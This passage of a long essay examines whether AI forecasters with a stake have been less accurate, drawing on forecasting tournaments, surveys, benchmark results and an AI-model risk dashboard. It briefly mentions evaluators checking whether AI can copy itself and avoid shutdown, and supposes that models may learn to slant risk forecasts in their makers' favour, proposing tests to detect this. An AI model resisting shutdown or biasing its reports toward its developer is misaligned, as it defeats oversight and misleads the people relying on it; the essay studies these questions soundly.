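The participants also looked for cruxes, questions that would resolve by 2030 and change people's estimates the most. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The sceptics would worry more if evaluators found such abilities, and the worried group would worry less if they did not, so both groups passed the test of letting evidence count in either direction. Yet resolving one of the top cruxes would close only about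 5% of the gap between the groups on average, or roughly one percentage point out of 20.

The effect is so small mostly because the groups were so far apart, though it can look like stubbornness. To move from 0.12% to 20%, a sceptic would need evidence about 200 times more likely if a catastrophe is coming than if it isn't. A single test result before 2030 will rarely be that strong.

The groups largely agreed about capabilities. Both thought it about 90% likely that AI would outperform people at more than 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100. They disagreed about what would happen afterwards. The median worried participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, and the median sceptic in 2450. The median worried participant put the chance of a very bad outcome from AI within the next thousand years at 40%, and the median sceptic put it at 30%.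 Such outcomes included extinction and a collapse in population or wellbeing.

Much of the disagreement came from different starting points. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. The worried group started from the fact that more intelligent species have often driven less intelligent ones to extinction. One reader of the study suggested checking whether the worried group also trusted long arguments on other subjects, because trusting them only about AI would look like special pleading. Another replied that anyone predicting something unprecedented has to rely on such arguments.

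In the same discussion, a reader argued that the worried experts had more reason to resist changing their minds, because if they are right they may be among the most important people in history. A superforecaster who moved from 0.1% to 2%, by contrast, would give up very little. This is plausible, but the worried group's median moved by five percentage points and the sceptics' by only 0.02. In odds, which suit very small probabilities better, the two groups moved by similar proportions. Superforecasters may also have an identity to protect, as people who do not fall for dramatic stories.

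The study was small, and it could not have shown how typical experts respond to argument, because the organisers chose people who disagreed strongly. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, also helped to pick the worried group. The study does bear directly on group loyalty, because a highly informative question for both groups was whether their own peers would change their minds about AI risk. Following one's peers can be sensible, since they may have noticed something new, but if everyone waits for the others to change their minds first, a group can keep a forecast that many of its members privately doubt.

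## Whether forecasters with a stake have been less accurate about AI

Several contests and surveys sort forecasters by occupation, and many of their questions about AI have now resolved. Most forecasters predicted too little progress, and superforecasters, who had the least to gain from either answer, were often the furthest off. If stakes distorted forecasts, people with nothing to gain should have come closest, and people who own shares in AI companies should have predicted too much progress. However, occupation is a rough guide to a forecaster's stake. A proper test would put the same questions to everyone in advance, record what each person stood to gain and score the answers later, which researchers have not done.

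### Todd's comparison of four groups

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of AI results with four groups' predictions. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. The leaders of AI companies were almost the only people who overestimated it, and by Todd's account they were not far off. Developments they expected within six months tended to take six to 18 months.

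Forecasts of AI scores on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems that OpenAI paid for, give an idea of the size of the errors. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel what AI would score by 2030. The median expert predicted 75% and the median member of the public 50%, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025). Todd, who sat on the panel, predicted 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% by 2030. AI systems reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026.

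Forecasts of METR's time horizons, the length of task an AI system can complete at a given success rate, were also too low. Most forecasters expected a horizon of three hours at 80% success by the end of 2026, but AI systems reached it in April. Todd had said six hours, which he thinks is about right. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue (recent sales scaled up to a full year) to reach $90 billion by the end of 2026. It had reached $100 billion by July.

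Todd and most others expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and he thinks they were right. His own median forecast for the leading companies' revenue, $225 billion by the end of the year, may prove too high.

Todd is also an interested party. He co-founded 80,000 Hours, a careers charity that encourages people to work on AI risk, and he writes a newsletter about human-level AI. In March 2025 he argued that there was a significant chance of human-level AI by 2030, and many readers accused him of believing the hype of AI chief executives. If the executives were nearly right, then he was too. He has little to lose by admitting that he was too slow, because that makes his subject look more urgent.

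His stake hardly matters for the FrontierMath comparison, since he made his panel forecasts before the results came in and others can check the scores. It matters more for his verdict on company leaders, because their forecasts come mostly from speeches and interviews, and whoever scores them has to decide which remarks to count.

Todd attributes his own errors to two mistakes that careful people with no stake could easily make. Progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster trend would last, so he often forecast something halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misread low scores. On many benchmarks, a rise from 2% to 4% represents about as much progress as a later rise from 10% to 20%, so a forecaster who adds two points a year will forecast scores that are far too low.

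### Forecasters who already feared AI

Around the start of 2025, the AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress, asked 421 people to forecast the state of AI at the end of that year. It recruited them mainly through X and its own newsletter, and most were early in their careers. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, and three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that this would lead to something as bad as human extinction. If an ideological commitment to the danger of AI inflates capability forecasts, it should have inflated this group's.

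| Measure | When the survey opened | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research problems; 1 equals a human expert) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (repairs to real software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking competition tasks) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
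| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's most important problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

Epoch AI published these results in an analysis written with the AI Digest and the AI Futures Project, the nonprofit behind *AI 2027*. The respondents' forecasts were almost exactly right on two benchmarks, too high on one and too low on two. A general wish to see AI as powerful would have pushed all five forecasts up.

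One of the survey's forecasts was accurate in large part because OpenAI announced o3's FrontierMath score while the survey was open. *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* shows that this score was already higher than the median end-of-2025 forecast among people who answered before the announcement. Later respondents did much better because they had seen a result that OpenAI chose to publish, on a test it had commissioned.

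Respondents predicted scores on Cybench, a hacking test, less accurately than on any other benchmark. Some of them erred by allowing for the companies' interests, which was reasonable in principle. Many thought labs would avoid reporting a high score because it would bring unwelcome scrutiny, but the labs reported high scores anyway.

The respondents also gave a 60% probability that OpenAI would raise its own rating of how dangerous its models were in cybersecurity, 65% for models acting autonomously, and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three. Under the usual scoring rule, which squares the gap between each probability and the result, someone who answered 50% every time would have scored slightly better. A fourth question, about persuasion, has no answer because OpenAI dropped the category from its framework. OpenAI controlled the results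 of all four questions, so forecasters had to predict what it would say about the danger as well as the danger itself.

Respondents' largest error was underestimating revenue, the opposite of what critics of hype would expect. The survey gave them a partly outdated starting figure, but Epoch AI calculates that even a forecast that revenue would triple from the correct figure would have reached only about $19 billion. Revenue actually grew almost fivefold. Respondents overestimated public concern by a factor of about three. People who worry about a danger may expect others to start worrying too, though Epoch AI suspects that many respondents just picked a round number.

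Within the survey, respondents who expected human-level AI by 2030 made higher benchmark forecasts than those who expected it later. The later group was slightly more accurate, but the difference was not statistically significant. This is weak evidence about sceptics in general, because 90% of all respondents expected human-level AI by 2040 and hardly any thought AI was a bubble.

Forecasters worried about AI have sometimes predicted faster progress than occurred, as in *AI 2027*. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that the quantities they had forecast were changing at about 65% of the predicted pace, and later revised that figure to about 75%. At 75%, a milestone that the scenario placed a year ahead would take 16 months. They were grading their own forecasts, and other ways of averaging gave figures up to 84%. But the scenario's revenue forecast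 was too low. According to Todd, it had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

Ajeya Cotra, who came third in the AI Digest survey and now works at METR, describes an error in the other direction in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). In January 2026, her median forecast was that by the end of the year AI would succeed half the time at software tasks that take a person 24 hours. Weeks later, METR estimated that a new Anthropic model already succeeded half the time at tasks of about 12 hours, and by March she considered her forecast much too conservative. METR's estimate was very uncertain, ranging from about 5 to 66 hours.

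### Superforecasters against experts

Between June and October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 superforecasters and subject experts predicted risks from AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. The organisers rewarded accuracy and persuasive argument. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that 38 of the 172 questions had resolved by mid-2025, and that the superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall.

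The overall result hides a difference between the groups on AI, because the resolved questions also covered subjects such as renewable energy, carbon capture and bioweapons. According to Longterm Wiki, which summarises the institute's findings, superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to the AI results that then occurred, while experts had given 24.6%. Both groups had thought the results unlikely, but the experts, some of whom make a living from AI, were less surprised.

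The computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt saw something similar in forecasts he collected between 2021 and 2023. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, progress on a set of competition mathematics problems far exceeded what most forecasters had thought likely. Superforecasters recruited through the prediction company Hypermind underestimated this progress the most. Steinhardt's own forecasts and those of the crowd on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, did best. In the second year, machine learning researchers improved, while the superforecasters continued to guess too low.

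The researchers learned more from a year's results than the superforecasters did. Superforecasters usually do well by assuming that the world will change slowly, and that habit could explain both their good records in geopolitics and their poor ones on AI. A forecaster with no stake can therefore still lean consistently in one direction.

Older expert forecasts were not always too low. An Open Philanthropy analysis of a Metaculus tournament with cash prizes found that forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of research papers. In 2016, the research group AI Impacts asked 352 AI researchers about 32 milestones, such as folding laundry. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* reviewed their answers after ChatGPT appeared and found them "just right" overall. Between 2016 and 2024, researchers' forecasts went from about right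 to much too slow, at least in mathematics, even though their financial stakes in AI grew, which should have made their forecasts more bullish.

### The mathematics forecasts

In the December 2024 survey that Alexander cites, AI Impacts also asked researchers when AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. The median answer was about 2054, according to Todd.

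On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced an AI-generated solution to one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for fluid flow. *Will AI kill us all---or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) reports that the work may have taken 10,000 AI agents and many millions of dollars in computing. The researchers' median forecast, made less than two years earlier, was off by 28 years.

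AI had already disproved the unit distance conjecture, a problem in geometry, in May. A mathematician wrote in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (2026) that he would have recommended the proof to the *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the field's top journals, "without any hesitation" if a human had submitted it, and that no earlier AI-generated proof had come close.

People who gave the question more attention did only slightly better. In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel about an easier target, whether by 2040 AI would solve a Millennium problem or substantially help someone solve one. The median expert gave a 60% chance, and a quarter of the experts gave less than 30%. Todd put the chance of a solution by the end of 2027 at 7%.

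Eric Schmidt, an Anthropic investor, was one of the few people who predicted it. Gary Marcus called Schmidt's July 2025 forecast "pure fantasy". Marcus has a stake too, because his own approach looks better when neural networks fall short. A reader who dismissed both men as interested parties would have been left with the academics' forecast of 2054. But many investors have made optimistic claims about AI, and Schmidt's stands out only because it came true.

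### Whether affiliation changes the forecast

Most questions about AI have not resolved yet, but researchers can still check whether people with different employers answer them differently. Murphy and colleagues compared the answers of 339 experts on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, who include prominent academics, economists, policy specialists and technical staff at leading AI companies. Differences between computer scientists, economists, industry professionals and policy professionals were small and rarely statistically significant. Superforecasters expected slightly less progress than the experts did.

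This is evidence against the idea that people simply forecast what their employers would like, but the categories are broad. "Industry" includes people with very different amounts of equity, and a median can hide how a minority's forecasts differ from the rest. For example, if 40 industry panellists gave forecasts spread evenly between 50% and 90%, their median would be 70%. Adding ten lab employees with valuable shares who all said 95% would raise the median only to about 75%.

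The experts disagreed far more with lab leaders, who were predicting that human-level or superhuman AI would arrive between 2026 and 2029. The average panellist gave only a 23% chance that the world in 2030 would look most like the panel's "rapid" scenario, the one closest to the leaders' claims, and a 28% chance that progress would level off near its 2025 state. Leaders have much more equity than most of their staff, but they also see unreleased models and would probably not have founded AI companies if they had expected slow progress.

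AI Impacts also found agreement on risk between researchers in industry and academia. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) describes its 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers. Their median estimate of the chance of human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power was 5% or 10%, depending on the question's wording. The median was at least 5% in both industry and academia. This lends some support to Alexander's claim that people outside the companies are as worried as those inside, although many industry researchers do not work for a leading lab.

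Surveys like this depend on who replies. AI Impacts wrote to about 20,000 researchers and heard from 15% of them. People who work on AI safety were probably keener to take part, as AI Impacts' *FAQ* concedes. Some colleagues even wrote to make sure that others in the field had received an invitation. Katja Grace, who has led the survey since 2016, gives several reasons to think that this did not produce the result:

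- The invitation described the topic as the future of AI progress and did not mention risk. Respondents received about $50, which gave people with no interest in the subject a reason to answer.
- About 95% of those who answered anything reached the end, so people did not leave in large numbers when they came to the questions about extinction.
- Only 10.3% had taken a particular interest in the social effects of smarter-than-human machines, and most safety researchers would be in that group.
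- Among respondents who had thought about those effects only a little or very little, the median was still 5%.

The last point is the most persuasive, because someone who has barely considered extinction has no cause to promote. But for the same reason, their estimate contains very little information. The answers also changed with the wording of the questions, and Grace treats them as rough guesses.

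Refusals can bias the result in the other direction. When AI Impacts asked people why they were declining the 2024 survey, two of the 12 who replied were declining partly to prevent effects they expected such research to have, such as support for slowing AI down. Researchers who had studied in Asia as undergraduates responded to the survey less often than average and gave higher estimates of the risk, so the overall estimates would have been higher if more of them had responded.

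Forecasts have also changed considerably while most people's stakes stayed the same. AI Impacts reported that the expected wait for human-level performance fell by one to five decades, depending on the question, in the fourteen months between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. The later survey covered more conferences, which may account for some of the change, but ChatGPT also came out between the two surveys.

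### Better information or a convenient incentive

Todd judged company leaders' forecasts to be fairly close. This may be because they knew more than outsiders did. Or they may predict fast progress whatever the evidence, because that helps them raise money, and progress happened to be fast.

One fast period is not enough to distinguish these explanations. Suppose an informed leader predicts fast progress 80% of the time when it is coming and 20% of the time when it isn't, while a booster predicts it 95% of the time either way. If a reader thinks the two types are equally common and hears a leader correctly predict a fast period, the chance that the leader is informed falls from 50% to 46%, because a booster was more likely to make that prediction.

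We would learn far more from a slow period. A leader who had predicted fast progress would then have only a 17% chance of being informed, while one who had predicted slow progress would have a 94% chance. The same reasoning applies to superforecasters, whose caution would look like good judgment if AI had stalled in 2025.

Counting more questions from the same period does not help much, because scores in mathematics, coding and computer use all rose for some of the same reasons. Someone who was right about one was likely to be right about the rest. Studies of biased stock analysts could compare recommendations for many separate companies, some of which did well while others did badly, but forecasts about AI can be checked against only one recent history.

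Insiders with better information should also be able to tell which abilities are about to improve and which are stuck, whereas boosters would predict rapid progress in everything. To check this, researchers would need leaders' forecasts on a fixed list of questions, recorded in advance. They mostly have quotations instead, and their conclusions can depend on which quotations they choose.

AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks what it describes as the loudest public predictions. Of the five it had settled by August, only one came true. The four misses included Elon Musk's forecast that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, Sam Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce that year, and Dario Amodei's that AI would write 90% of code. Loud predictions tend to be extreme, so a list of them will make leaders look less accurate than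 a fair sample would. The standard of success also matters, because a leader's forecast of six months for something that takes 18 counts as useful under Todd's rule of thumb but as a miss in a ledger with deadlines.

The wording of a forecast can also make it look more impressive than it is. *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, from the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, argues that engineers would be much less than ten times as productive if AI wrote 90% of their code. AI makes it easy to produce large amounts of low-value code, which raises the percentage without adding much useful work. Similarly, a sceptic can score well by predicting the failure of something that few people expected to succeed.

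Anthropic has given outsiders one better test. In March 2025 it told the White House's science office that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027, meaning systems that match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most fields, including biology, computer science, mathematics and engineering. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* notes that no other AI company seems to have an official forecast of this kind, and explains why its writer doubted Anthropic's. Because the company committed to the forecast in writing and described what would count, nobody can accuse critics of picking it in hindsight. The deadline is now close, and the proofs of 2026 have made the mathematical part look much more reasonable than it did. But a single forecast can't settle whether the company knew more or was just optimistic.

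### From benchmarks to extinction

Someone who predicts benchmark scores well may still be wrong about what AI can do at work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares time horizons estimated from benchmarks with figures OpenAI and Google had published about tasks inside their own companies. At 80% success, the benchmark estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. At OpenAI's ratio, a model with an estimated time horizon of 33 hours would manage only about an hour of real research work. Naam also found that the gap was growing.

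If he is right, some of the forecasters who predicted benchmark scores most accurately were too optimistic about what benchmarks are supposed to measure. But his figures depend on what the companies chose to measure and release. Google published its data with the documents for Gemini 4 Argon, where a low figure is reassuring. Revenue has also beaten most forecasts, even the one in *AI 2027*, which would be odd if the models had little practical use.

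Accuracy about capabilities is an even weaker guide to accuracy about extinction risk. An estimate of extinction risk multiplies the chance that AI will become powerful enough by the chance that it will then cause a catastrophe. Suppose a superforecaster puts these at 30% and 1%, which gives a risk of 0.3%, and a worried expert puts them at 70% and 30%, which gives 21%. If the expert is right about capabilities and the superforecaster adopts the 70%, the superforecaster's estimate rises only to 0.7%, a thirtieth of the expert's. Almost all of their disagreement is about whether powerful AI would cause a catastrophe, which no benchmark tests.

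In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38%, and the median expert put it at 3%. The experts have predicted AI progress more accurately, which is a reason to trust them more about how soon powerful systems will arrive. It is a much weaker reason to prefer their estimate of extinction risk, which also depends on whether people can control such systems and how governments respond. The AI Digest's respondents predicted benchmarks well but expected three times as much public concern as there was, and they thought it unlikely that OpenAI would raise its rating for biological and chemical weapons within the year.

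## Whether any informed forecaster has no stake

AI experts have predicted AI progress better than superforecasters have, and many of them also gain more from what people believe about it. Someone who wants to defend interested forecasters can turn that pattern into a general argument:

1. Forecasting AI well takes close knowledge of it.
2. People gain close knowledge by working on AI, investing in it or studying its dangers.
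3. Each of these activities gives them a stake in what forecasts say.
4. Every informed forecaster is therefore an interested party.
5. A rule against interested parties removes either everyone or everyone who knows anything.

On the imaginary panel, such a rule would remove the engineer, the investor, the evaluator and the campaigner. The superforecaster's answer of 20% would become the panel's result, so one outsider would decide whether developers need a licence. If the rule also counted the hope of further commissions as a stake, it would remove the superforecaster too and leave the panel empty.

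### How much a forecaster needs to know

General forecasting skill has not been enough to predict AI. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, calls the field an anomaly, where techniques that work elsewhere seem to fail. In the summer of 2026, he reports, the best human and AI forecasters gave AI only a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem that year, but OpenAI announced a solution in September.

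The AI researchers surveyed in 2024 did no better on that question, whereas the mostly early-career people who answered the AI Digest survey got two benchmarks almost exactly right. Following public results closely may therefore be nearly as useful as a job in the field, at least for forecasting test scores. (Most of those respondents also feared AI, so they are not examples of disinterest.)

Other questions need a different kind of knowledge. An engineer who has seen an unreleased model has no special knowledge of how quickly hospitals and law firms will reorganise around it. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked experts how AI would change the economy. The experts included 69 economists and 52 specialists from AI companies and policy, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study, which has the same title. They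 disagreed mainly about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and much less about how fast AI would progress.

So the first step of the argument holds best for short-range capability forecasts. The forecaster's stake matters less for these because anyone can soon check them.

The second step leaves out several ways to learn about AI. Reporters, teachers and heavy users learn a lot about it without building or funding it. Outsiders can also learn from insiders, as the sceptics did in the 2023 adversarial collaboration. But they can't learn from insiders what a company's unreleased models can do, because the company keeps that secret.

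### Superforecasters and their new competitors

Some superforecasters have a stake because they sell their predictions, though as a group they seem the most obvious candidates for disinterest, since tournaments reward them for accuracy and most have no career in AI. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* ends with an advertisement for the company's forecasts, which its professional superforecasters supply to governments, NGOs and businesses. Clients can now get forecasts from AI systems too. Hiring a team of superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks, according to Alexander, so superforecasters who sell forecasts have good reason to hope that clients think machines can't match them.

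ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI systems with superforecasters. In July 2026 the institute reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several systems had become statistically indistinguishable from the humans. The best came from Cassi AI. If it and the superforecasters were equally accurate, a gap at least as large as the one observed would occur by chance 41% of the time. On questions from prediction platforms, Cassi's system was the first AI to rank above the superforecasters' median.

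Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* called the announcement clickbait and made three main objections:

- The human scores come from a single exercise in 2024, in which superforecasters worked largely alone and rarely updated their answers. They normally work in teams, and teams do better.
- Many questions reward looking things up. One asked whether Messi would score more World Cup goals than Ronaldo.
- The machines may be copying. When an earlier model, GPT-4.5, could see prediction-market prices, its forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with them, and 1 would be a perfect match.

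Good Judgment has a stake here, but readers can check most of its claims without trusting the company. The institute itself had listed the 2024 baseline as a weakness and promised a new round with superforecasters in the autumn. Readers cannot check Good Judgment's claim that AI has not equalled superforecasters in the company's work for clients, because it gives no figures. It also admits that the sample is small, so this claim deserves more skepticism than the others.

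The institute has a stake in this dispute too. Two months later it launched a public dashboard of AI-generated risk forecasts, which few people would consult if they thought AI was bad at forecasting.

The two organisations had already disagreed in February, over the institute's panel survey. The median superforecaster on that panel expected AI to beat the ForecastBench standard by 2028, while the median expert said 2030 and the median member of the public 2033. The institute described superforecasters as the most bullish group. Good Judgment objected that this left out the superforecasters' reasons. Many of them thought that the test's design favoured machines and that losing would mean little. Superforecasters had the most to lose and still named the earliest date, which was close to a statement against interest. Their view that losing would mean little was more convenient for them, though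 it may also be correct.

Some human forecasters now have a stake in AI forecasters' success. Robert de Neufville, who writes a newsletter about forecasting, argued in 2025 that the best language models could not compete with the best people on social and political questions. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), he wrote that the models had come close, and disclosed that he had been working with Preseen, an AI forecasting company. Readers can't tell how much that work influenced him, but they can look up the tournament he cites, in which AI agents held five of the top ten places at the time.

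The newest results come from Metaculus, which compares its own professional forecasters with AI bots. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by an average of 0.26 points a question, a lead far too small to distinguish from luck. The lead had been 20.03 points in the second quarter of 2025 and 1.25 in spring 2026. Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* gives a margin of error for the spring figure that runs from a 4.87-point human lead to a 2.37-point bot lead.

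Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot in the summer. A team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by 12.08 points, so anyone who relies on a bot has to choose a good one.

On the imaginary panel, this commercial rivalry gives the superforecaster a slight reason to give a low estimate. Predicting that AI will soon do research without human direction also suggests to clients that a machine may soon be able to do the forecaster's job. But the superforecaster's record depends on being right, and one panel answer is unlikely to drive away many clients.

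### Academics who have nobody to please

A tenured professor can publish an unpopular forecast without losing her job, but she may still want grants, consulting work, and jobs at AI companies for her students. Retirement removes most of those interests. Geoffrey Hinton is the best-known retiree warning about AI. He cited both his age and the danger of AI when he left Google, and he does not need a career in the field.

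He does have a public position, with a famous name attached to it. In *The problem with P(doom)*, Harford (2026) lists motives for forecasting that are unrelated to accuracy, including attention and reputation. His example is Roger Babson, an early economic forecaster who used ideas borrowed from Isaac Newton. The method did not work especially well, so Babson heavily advertised the forecasts that happened to come true.

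In a recent BBC interview, Hinton called a 10% chance of doom "not unreasonable", but added that nobody really knows how to make a sensible estimate. Someone who mainly wanted a reputation as a prophet would probably not say that. It also makes his 10% less useful, since he means it as a rough guess. He has also been outside the industry for three years, so he can't know its newest systems as well as the people building them.

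Academics who have never spoken publicly about AI risk have even less at stake. Many of them answered the AI Impacts surveys. Giving an unusual answer brought them no fame, but their answers were rough guesses.

### The economists of the Clark Center

Economists might be a better choice, since they study the effects of new technologies and most don't build them. The Clark Center, part of the University of Chicago's business school, regularly asks panels of economists whether they agree with statements about policy. Panellists can add comments, according to its *US Economic Experts Panel* page.

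The Clark Center's *AI Risks* (2026), published in late September, mentions the warnings from Anthropic's staff and the cynics' explanation for them, then turns to the financial dangers of the AI boom, such as overvalued shares and loans from chip suppliers to their own customers. The centre surveyed its finance experts about these dangers but did not ask them for a probability of extinction.

Chicago Booth Review's *Does the Economy Have Too Much Riding on AI?* printed comments from six of them. Three addressed whether the scale of the investment puts the wider economy at risk. Steve Kaplan of Chicago agreed that it does, but thought the expected benefits made the gamble extremely favourable. Loretta Mester of the University of Pennsylvania also agreed, citing the growing debts of the companies that supply computing power. John Cochrane of Stanford disagreed because he thought wars and financial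 crises, which hit many industries at once, are more dangerous than a bad bet in one.

The other three discussed whether the circulation of money within the AI industry adds to the risk. Darrell Duffie of Stanford said it makes the system more fragile. Jonathan Parker of MIT thought it could protect those outside the industry, because losses would fall on the industry more than on banks and pension funds. Campbell Harvey of Duke was uncertain. He saw a resemblance to the equipment makers that lent to their customers in 1999, but noted that Nvidia's loans are small compared with the cash it earns.

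These are informed answers to questions about finance. Harvey needs to understand Nvidia's balance sheet, but his point doesn't depend on whether the next model can do research. Kaplan's expectation of very high benefits does depend on a capability forecast, and his training as a finance professor gives him no special insight into that.

In July 2026 more than 200 other economists, along with 16 Nobel laureates, signed a statement urging institutions to act on AI. Lichtenberg's *'We are driving in the fog'* (2026) presented the statement as an admission of how little the profession knew. KSAT's *Hundreds of economists say 'we must act now' on AI's economic impact* (2026), an Associated Press story, adds that some executives from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI also signed. The economists who signed now have a public position on AI, which they share with people who own a good deal of the industry.

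AI may also take over part of their work. *Robot economists' rise* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) describes AI tools as shockingly good at much of what economists do. Jason Furman, a Harvard economist who advised President Obama, told Irwin and Brown that every conversation with colleagues mixed "excitement, angst and confusion". Economists' stake here is mostly in the outcome, because predicting that AI will stall would not protect their jobs.

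### Forecasts made by AI models

A language model owns no shares, draws no salary and has no grant to renew. If it could also forecast well, it would look like a counterexample to the claim that no expert is both informed and disinterested.

In September, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) introduced a dashboard of AI models' estimates of the probability of disaster. The Automated AI Risk Outlook, or AIRO, uses the four eligible models that score highest on Epoch AI's index of general capability, with no more than one from each model family. Each model chooses its own web searches, reads the results and submits probabilities with a short explanation and its main sources, according to the institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026). The published figure is the equally weighted median of the four forecasts, and the models forecast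 again every week.

The institute had asked its panel of human experts similar questions in May and June. A catastrophe here means an event that kills at least a tenth of the world's population.

| Event | AIRO, September 2026 | Human experts |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe caused by AI, by 2030 | 0.47% | 0.3% |
| Catastrophe caused by AI, by 2050 | 6% | 2% |
| Catastrophe caused by AI, by 2100 | 12.3% | 5% |
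| Catastrophe from any cause, by 2050 | 8.5% | 4.2% |
| Catastrophe from any cause, by 2100 | 19% | 10% |

The models' forecasts are gloomier than the experts', almost entirely because of AI. Subtracting the AI figure for 2050 from the figure for all causes leaves about 2.5% for everything else in the models' forecasts and about 2.2% in the experts'. (This is approximate, because medians don't subtract exactly.) The difference seems to be specific to AI, the subject in which the models' makers have a stake.

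Of the four models at launch, OpenAI made GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.5 Pro, and Anthropic made Fable 5.1 and Opus 5. A company could unintentionally pass its stake on to its models. During training, people and automated graders reward some answers over others. A model may learn to give low probabilities if they prefer calm replies to questions about AI killing people, or high ones if the human graders fear AI and reward answers that take the danger seriously. Models also learn from text by journalists, novelists and campaigners, so their forecasts could be biased for reasons unrelated to their makers' finances.

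The individual forecasts for 2050 do not divide neatly by company. They ranged from 1.5% for Opus 5 to 7.5% for GPT-6 Astra, with a median of 6%. The median of four forecasts is the average of the middle two, and neither of those could exceed 7.5%, so both must have been at least 4.5%. Fable 5.1's forecast was therefore at least three times that of Opus 5, although Anthropic made both models, and it was closer to the forecasts of OpenAI's models.

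Opus 5's figure of 1.5% is also far below that of Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, whom the Forecasting Research Institute cites as having put the chance of human extinction within the next few decades at 25%. A critic could still call 1.5% convenient for a company that wants to sell a safe product, but could equally have called 25% convenient for a company that wants to look powerful. If any answer would be taken as proof of influence, the answer can't be used to test for it, so a fair test has to state in advance what influence would look like.

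One such test would swap the companies' names. Researchers could ask each model for the chance that an Anthropic system causes a billion-dollar accident next year, and then ask the same about an OpenAI system. If Anthropic's models give 2% for Anthropic and 4% for OpenAI, while OpenAI's models give the reverse, each set of models favours its own maker. If both sets give 2% for Anthropic and 4% for OpenAI, the gap may just reflect a real difference between the companies.

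A developer could also compare its model's forecasts before and after the final stages of training, which shape how the model answers people. If the estimate for AI disasters falls by half while the estimates for pandemics and wars stay the same, the final training has changed the model's forecasts about AI specifically, not about disasters in general. Outsiders could make this comparison only if the developer released both versions. Even then, they would not know whether the training had introduced a bias or corrected an error.

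Readers can also use AIRO's own data to check whether Anthropic's models rely on Anthropic's documents more than OpenAI's models do, though a model's short explanation may leave out whatever moved its estimate. The dashboard also covers much smaller harms, which Harford considers one of its advantages because people can observe them. If the models repeatedly forecast too few AI accidents but get other kinds of accident about right, they are biased about AI. Those results will take years to collect.

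Adding models from other developers would also help. AIRO limits the number of models from each family but not from each company. Suppose four models would each forecast 6% without bias, but one company's training halves its models' forecasts. If the company has one model in the group, the median stays at 6%. If it has two, the median falls to 4.5%. The institute could add systems from xAI and Google DeepMind, which have also reached likely parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench. Adding them would not remove a bias that all AI developers share. The group would need a strong model trained by a university or a public body to do that.

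AI models also fall short on knowledge. They work from public sources, as superforecasters do, and they have underestimated AI progress too. AIRO asks them how the risk would change if AI advanced faster than expected, and their median answer was that the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 would be 1.42 times as high, or about 0.67%. But Alexander reports that models did significantly worse on such "if" questions than on ordinary ones when the institute tested them about a year earlier. The experts he spoke to think the models have improved but still trail the best humans.

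The AI forecasters that companies sell do not avoid these problems. Alexander (2026) explains in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* that such a product is usually a model like ChatGPT or Claude inside a program that guides it through a long research process. The seller has a healthy incentive because it earns more if the forecasts prove accurate, but any lean that OpenAI or Anthropic trained into the model may remain.

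### What survives of the argument

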